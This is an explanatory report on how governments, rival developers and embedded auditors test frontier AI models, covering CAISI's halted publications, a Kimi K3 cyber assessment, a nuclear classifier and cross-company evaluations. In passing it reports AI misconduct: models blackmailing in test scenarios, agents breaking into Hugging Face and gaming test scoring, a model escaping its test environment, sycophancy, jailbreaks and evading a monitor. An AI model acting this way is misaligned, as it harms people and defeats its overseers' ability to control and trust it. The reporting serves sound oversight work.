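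Developers often give CAISI a version of their model with reduced safeguards or none. These safeguards normally include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters to block what it might still answer. If the model refuses to help with an attack, a tester learns that the safeguards held, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks without safeguards and only 5 with them. The score of 5 reflects the risk from an ordinary user, while the score of 60 is closer to the risk from someone who gets past the safeguards.

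Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests. The agreements also support work in classified settings, although a year earlier the department had described CAISI's evaluations as unclassified. Testers in a classified setting can ask secret questions, but the results may then be secret too.

The announcement does not mention whether testers learn how a developer trained the model, how long they have to test it, or who decides what to publish. It lists voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI within government as the purposes of sharing information.

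The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also tested models since 2023 and has no direct regulatory powers. Some of its findings reach the public through system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. This is evidence that UK AISI finds real vulnerabilities. But the developer writes the card, so readers cannot tell whether UK AISI would have described them as more severe.

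### How CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI's announcement of the May agreements was online for less than a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page had disappeared by 11 May, and that the Commerce Department and the White House had not responded to its questions. The text survived partly because NIST had also sent it in an email bulletin.

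The following month, officials stopped the test reports as well. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those who gave the instruction, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and republished by the Hindustan Times. The story also said that White House officials had ordered the removal of the May announcement. CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials resented Executive Order 14409 because they thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

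Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, then wrote to the administration asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, wrote to ask why it had blocked the reports. Both letters cite the Journal's story, so they don't independently confirm the halt. The White House's response to the Journal is better evidence, because it praised Cairncross without denying the story. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) also supports the story, since it described the centre in November as no longer publishing its research.

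The halt was not complete. In July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. In October Scale AI released a chemistry test it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and that Scale tried it on about 30 models. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Both publications involved a partner outside the administration, which may have made them harder to stop.

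Even before June, much of CAISI's work had stayed private. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in August, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025, compared with more than 40 evaluations of all kinds by May 2026. The article was written by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, who recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders could not make up their minds.

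The published evaluations include both favorable and unfavorable findings about Chinese models. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that it might resist hijacking better than other downloadable Chinese models. Khanna was worried about omissions. Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to test Chinese models for censorship and official talking points and publish the results "as appropriate", but he cited reports that these findings were missing from the latest evaluations.

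Selective publication can mislead readers even if every report is accurate. Suppose an institute tests 40 models and finds a serious fault in 10 of them, or 25 per cent. If officials hold back half of the bad results and publish everything else, readers see 5 faults in 35 reports, or 14 per cent. Readers could not detect the omission without knowing how many tests the institute had run.

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly during the same months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

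By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

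Critics told the news agency that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hoped that closer ties would bring influence and money to the centre, and both could happen. If the October report is right, one of the people who reportedly stopped CAISI's publications will now supervise some of its senior staff.

### Kimi K3: ten attempts at a simulated network

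The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much an institute can reveal without publishing a guide for attackers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July. They did not need early access because the model was already on sale, but the way Moonshot hosted it limited which tests they could run.

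One was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

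The other test was a "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model can attack safely. The Last Ones, the range used here, has about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest by itself. Each attempt ends when the model has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes.

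Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts and completed the whole attack once. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the strongest American models averaged step 28.5. In earlier tests, the two most reliable models had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

Ten attempts per model are enough to show a large difference but not to measure a success rate precisely. If Kimi K3 and the best model were equally capable, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance that Kimi K3 had at most one of their eight combined successes. The best model is therefore very probably more reliable. But a model that succeeds a third of the time in the long run would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at most one success in ten attempts, and a model that succeeds only 2 per cent of the time would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. The result shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes complete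 this attack, but its long-run success rate could be well above or below one in ten.

The institutes also combine results from several tests into a single score. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of tasks has odds of 1 to 1, so 400 more points would raise its odds to 10 to 1, and it would solve about 91 per cent. UK AISI and CAISI warn that Kimi K3's score is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

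They also disclose how the range differs from a real company's network, and each difference makes the attack easier. Nobody defends the simulated network, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the builders deliberately left a route through it. The institutes therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in.

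A university with enough computers could repeat the ExploitBench test, because the benchmark is public and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3. It could not repeat the comparison with American models, because the institutes don't name them in the text and tested them with safeguards disabled. The assessment also doesn't include a record of what Kimi K3 did in its ten attempts. Such a record matters because evaluators who check only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way, as the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press.

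According to Khanna, independent researchers found in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. The joint assessment did not cover this. Moonshot could not have prevented the discovery by withdrawing the researchers' access, as a developer can with an unreleased model.

### The nuclear classifier

A hacking test is fairly easy to mark because the attack either works or fails, but a company cannot check answers about nuclear weapons this way. If a model writes a plausible paragraph on weapon design, staff without clearances cannot tell whether it is dangerous or nonsense, because the correct answer is secret. A cleared expert who told them which sentences were right would reveal the information the test was supposed to protect.

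The NNSA, which has such experts, therefore began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two organisations had also built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers, who turned the list into software. The classifier had to let through students' questions about reactors and patients' questions about radiation treatment, but flag requests for help with a weapon.

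Anthropic tested the classifier on several hundred artificial prompts. It reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms, and that its overall accuracy in preliminary testing was 96 per cent.

Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If these figures came from the same test, about three-quarters of the prompts must have been about weapons, but nearly all real conversations on nuclear subjects are harmless. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 were worrying, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate. The detection and false-alarm rates are therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

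Even the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 150 of the prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them, yet it would raise about 20,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Anthropic reported that the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of news from the Middle East once it was in use, and that a second automated check cleared them.

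The test also resembles verification more than validation. Artificial prompts can show whether the software follows the NNSA's list. They can show whether the list would catch a skilled person who broke a weapons question into innocent-looking pieces only if someone with weapons knowledge wrote prompts that did this. Outsiders cannot judge how well the prompts covered such tricks, because the warning signs, the NNSA's own questions and its detailed findings about Claude remain private.

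The NNSA did not depend on Anthropic for money and had good reason to want dangerous conversations caught. But it helped build the classifier, so its approval is not an outside review. Weapon scientists from a laboratory that had not worked on the list could try to defeat the classifier and publish only how many of their attempts succeeded. The public would learn more from that result than from the 96 per cent figure, and the scientists would not have to reveal any questions.

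### Who could stop an unwelcome result?

Governments fund both institutes, but the British one has a much larger budget. The Associated Press puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts it at $15 million by including half of a two-year $10 million government loan, and says that UK AISI has almost six times as much. The two comparisons imply similar British budgets, between $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

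Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that it struggled to recruit experts who could earn much more in industry, FedScoop reported. The former State Department official writing in Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust programme, including regular tests of Chinese models. More money would let the centre run more attempts and build more of its own tests, but would not give it the right to publish them.

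Neither institute can make a developer act on its findings. CAISI apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, and that senior officials and business leaders with access to the president mattered more.

A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre. But the bill would protect the centre's reports only if it also covered their publication, just as the law on warheads requires the energy and defence secretaries to pass on the laboratory directors' letters unaltered.

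Voluntary access puts a different kind of pressure on testers, because an institute that embarrasses a developer may get the next model later, with less time to test it, or not at all. This might explain why CAISI's best-known reports are about Chinese models, whose developers it doesn't rely on for early access. But dependence on developers doesn't have to stop an institute from publishing. UK AISI depends on the same American companies, and until this year its extensive published work covered only American systems, according to Just Security. In August it also reported AI agents' unauthorised actions on the live internet. Political control is therefore a better explanation for the American halt.

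Developers have their own reasons to cooperate with government testers. The testers find weaknesses that a company can repair before release, and a company that suddenly excluded them would look as though it had something to hide. OpenAI has publicly asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. It may want a competent tester, but it may also prefer to be tested by a civilian institute without legal powers rather than by the NSA. Readers cannot tell from published reports whether an institute toned down a finding or avoided a test to keep a developer's cooperation.

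The simplest protection would be to agree on the terms of publication before anyone knows the result. The terms could require the institute to publish a short summary within, say, 60 days of a model's release, whatever it found. Security officials could remove details that would help an attacker, but not the conclusion, and the developer could add a reply. For models that are never released, the institute could publish a yearly count of tests completed and results withheld. NIST released part of such a count in May, when it mentioned the 40 evaluations in the announcement that the Commerce Department then took down.

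## Rival developers and outside auditors as checks on AI evaluation

The Trump administration could stop CAISI from publishing because it is part of the government. The administration has less control over rival developers and private evaluators, who also know enough to challenge a company's claims about its own models. But rivals compete with the company for customers, and private evaluators need its permission to examine anything that isn't already on sale.

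### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. These tests are the closest AI developers have come to the way Los Alamos and Livermore assess each other's warheads.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic ran the same tests on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and, for comparison, two Claude models, all of them already public. Each company used the other's models through the API, as outside programmers do, and relaxed some of the filters that normally surround its own. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. By contrast, the law entitles a dual validation team from Livermore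 to the whole archive of nuclear tests.

Anthropic used Claude to do most of the testing. Researchers wrote 250 short instructions, each describing a situation to explore. A version of Claude then invented the details and played the user in about 1,000 conversations with 16 messages from each side, and in 250 longer ones. Claude also graded the conversations, usually without being told which model it was grading, and the researchers read some of them.

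Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", meaning badly at odds with what its developers intended. But when their standing instructions encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan crimes, usually after a simple request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear. In the worst cases, a model first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then encouraged the delusions a few messages later.

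OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models in turn. They followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's models refused less often and gave more false answers.

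### How far to trust the comparison

Both companies warned readers not to treat the results as exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and the software required OpenAI's models to write their commands to other programs as ordinary text. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with these commands in about 6 per cent of all conversations. In another test, models had to complete a harmful task without a monitoring program detecting it. The Claude models succeeded far more often, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

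Each company had also designed some tests around the faults of its own models. OpenAI's testers had found one set of prompts by attacking OpenAI models, then used them unchanged on Claude. Claude may have scored well only because its weak points were elsewhere. Anthropic had written a set of blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind. In a modified version, o3 still resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of attempts and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic recommends treating such results as proof that a behaviour can occur, not as a measure of how often it will.

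The models' ranking also depended on the testing method. In the long conversations, o3 did as well as the Claude models or better on most measures. Anthropic then used a second automated tester, which chose how to probe each model and investigated each one 50 times, and o3's advantage disappeared.

The exercise came too late to affect any decision to release these models. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared. But outsiders could read both reports in full, and Anthropic was releasing many of its test materials for others to use.

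### A second agreement, apparently abandoned

Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, hoped that joint testing would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. But earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models (Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*).

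The two companies have not announced another exercise. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to one. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the talks as still under way and reports that, under the proposed terms, each company would have tested the other's commercial models through the API and kept none of the data. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays an account that the companies had started on contracts and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence because Ehsan writes for an investment site and had the story second-hand.

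Ehsan suggests why such a deal might fail. A tester can collect a model's answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation. Also, if a company released a model despite a rival's written warning and someone was harmed, the company would find it much harder to defend itself in court. That legal risk would discourage companies from volunteering, but it would also give them a strong reason to act on a rival's warning.

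### Would rivals be honest?

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wants all the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. He argues that developers would then at least be checking their competitors' work instead of their own. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he admitted none of his rivals had agreed.

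Critics can object that commercial pressure might bias the evaluations. A company could exaggerate a competitor's faults to win customers, or two companies could judge each other leniently because each will soon test the other. Ehsan also warns that large developers might use mutual approval to keep smaller ones out of the market.

The 2025 reports show little sign of exaggeration. Anthropic reported that o3 often did better than its own models, and that Claude Opus 4 was the most likely to contact outsiders about supposed wrongdoing without being told to. OpenAI reported that Claude was the best at following a developer's instructions. But neither company had much to gain from being harsh, since the models were already on sale and nobody was deciding whether to block one. They also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. A test that could delay a rival's new product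 by months would give them a much stronger incentive to exaggerate.

A rival's exaggeration is easier to catch than its leniency. If Anthropic claimed that an OpenAI model helped terrorists in half of all conversations, OpenAI or a university could check by running the same prompts. Nobody can rerun a test that a lenient rival chose not to run. To find out whether rivals look hard enough, a third party could train a hidden fault into a model, give it to both companies and see whether they report it. Even honest rivals may share blind spots, as Los Alamos and Livermore can.

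### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. OpenAI had already let in outside researchers after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test in July. The researchers came from two nonprofits: METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of them.

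The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They noticed gaps in the records of what the agents had done, and received more complete ones only on the last visit. There was far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

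OpenAI removed confidential information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions had been cut, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Their account suggests that a company can soften a report without demanding any changes, because evaluators want that company and others to invite them again.

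Asking who pays evaluators isn't enough, because those who took no fee would still depend on the company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to Reuters' unnamed sources. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it would keep the right to approve reports by new ones. It has named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information without approving the whole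 text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. This would protect trade secrets, but it would prevent an evaluator from noticing that one company had missed a problem another had found. A second weapons laboratory is useful in large part because it can catch problems the first one missed.

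On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the rules for them cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and Mother Jones the restrictions:

| Assessor | Task | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI picks the staff it may talk to, and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
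| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and error | A narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with "deep access" that nobody has defined |

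Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also objects that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of a team. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, considers the four assessors well chosen and their work valuable, but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

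That judgment seems right. The assessors may see source code, training data and unreleased models, far more than Anthropic saw in 2025. But a suspicious employee can ask a colleague directly, while an Apollo researcher can question only the people OpenAI has selected. The assessors could help outsiders by publishing a list of what they asked for and did not get.

### The accord and the law

OpenAI says these assessments also fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in late September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its single page does not specify how the reviews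 should work, so each company can apparently decide whom to appoint, what to show them and whether anyone else reads the result.

More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting minimum conditions for outside AI evaluation, according to Reuters. They want evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation, but no company has to accept these conditions.

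Unlike a pledge, a law can compel developers to accept outside audits. California's frontier AI act of 2025 requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to use any. California and Illinois have since turned to legislation on audits. The value of such a law depends on its details, and the law on the annual assessment of warheads offers a model because it specifies who reviews the work and what each letter must contain. An AI law could state who appoints the auditor, what the auditor may demand to see and which findings the company must publish. The company could still pay the auditor, as companies pay financial auditors, provided it could not dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome report.

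Courts can go further than any invited evaluator, because they can order a company to hand over documents. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents involving a "loss of control".

### Grades of assurance

A company that says it has been "audited" may have given auditors access for six days or for a year. Researchers have therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how strong a conclusion an audit can support. They define an audit as an outsider's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. The levels range from examining a system for a limited period to checking it continuously with methods that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors.

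The missing records at OpenAI show why the top level is so demanding. Nobody has accused the company of hiding them, but the researchers found the gaps only because they looked. An auditor at the top level would need a way to confirm that the records were complete without relying on the company's word. By this standard, Apollo's four months at OpenAI rank near the bottom of the scale, because the work has a fixed end and OpenAI controls part of the evidence.

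A related proposal grades access separately. Its top level gives testers access to the model's internal workings and comprehensive information about it. The proposal recommends this level for models far more capable than earlier ones and for cases where the release decision depends on the test. The 2025 exchange gave testers far less access than that.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Some of these disputes arise because each side has a secret. The developer will not hand over a model worth billions of dollars, and the tester, like the NSA, wants to keep its questions secret. CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data without revealing it, have worked on ways to run a test that keep both the model and the questions hidden.

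One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip whose contents stay encrypted even from the machine's owner. It works in five steps:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a short program that will put the questions to the model and mark the answers. Both inspect it.
2. The enclave loads the program and calculates its fingerprint, a number that would change if anyone altered a single character.
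3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. Both sides check that it matches the program they approved.
4. Only then does the developer send the encrypted model, and the tester the encrypted questions, each with a key that only the enclave can use.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result, such as a total score, and erases everything else.

The two sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and their own reading of the program. They also need to limit the number of runs, because even a total score can reveal something about the hidden questions. Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100. The developer then submits a version with its knowledge of chemistry removed, and the score falls to 20, so the developer learns that about 40 of the hidden questions involve chemistry.

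A dishonest developer could also submit a tamer model than the one it sells. To prevent this, the enclave could publish the model's fingerprint along with the score, and an inspector could later compare it with that of the model in use.

This method suits tests that a program can score, such as whether a hacking attempt succeeded. It is much less useful to someone like Greenblatt, who needs to read what the agents did and follow up anything odd. But the two sides could program the enclave to publish the score at the same moment it reports it to them, so that neither could suppress a bad result. The NSA could use such a system for its classified benchmark if it were willing to give up control over whether the results are published.

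### How AI models differ from warheads

Weapons scientists can compare their codes with records of more than a thousand nuclear explosions, but AI evaluators have no comparable archive of the disasters they are trying to prevent. Their ordinary tests can also be unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2 per cent of one mathematics test to 42 per cent of another.

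Evaluators also lack a settled theory, like the physics behind a weapons code, to predict how a model that behaves well in one conversation will behave in another. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the particular settings of a test. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic itself warned in November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. The sycophancy of 2025, for example, appeared only after several messages.

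Developers also replace their AI models within months. A warhead, by contrast, stays in service for decades, so a Livermore team can return to the W76 every year and build on its earlier work.

Unlike a warhead, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 of every 100 real situations, but recognises four tests out of five and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will record misbehaviour in only 1 test out of 100. Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be five times too low. The danger is plausible, because METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

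In other respects, AI evaluators are much better off. They can rerun a test that gave a surprising result the same afternoon, or change one word of the prompt and see what difference it makes, whereas designers who wanted to understand the W80's failure in the cold had to build and explode another warhead.

Public use then exposes faults that testers miss, a check that warheads in storage don't get. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,250 conversations would have only about a 1 per cent chance of catching it, but 10 million conversations with customers would produce about 100 such answers. Bowman and colleagues relied partly on this when they wrote that months of public use made further major surprises from the 2025 models unlikely.

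But customers can only find faults in models they can use, and some of those faults will have done harm before anyone reports them. Waiting for customer complaints would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own testing programme. An evaluator who saw only finished products through a public API could not have noticed it beforehand either.
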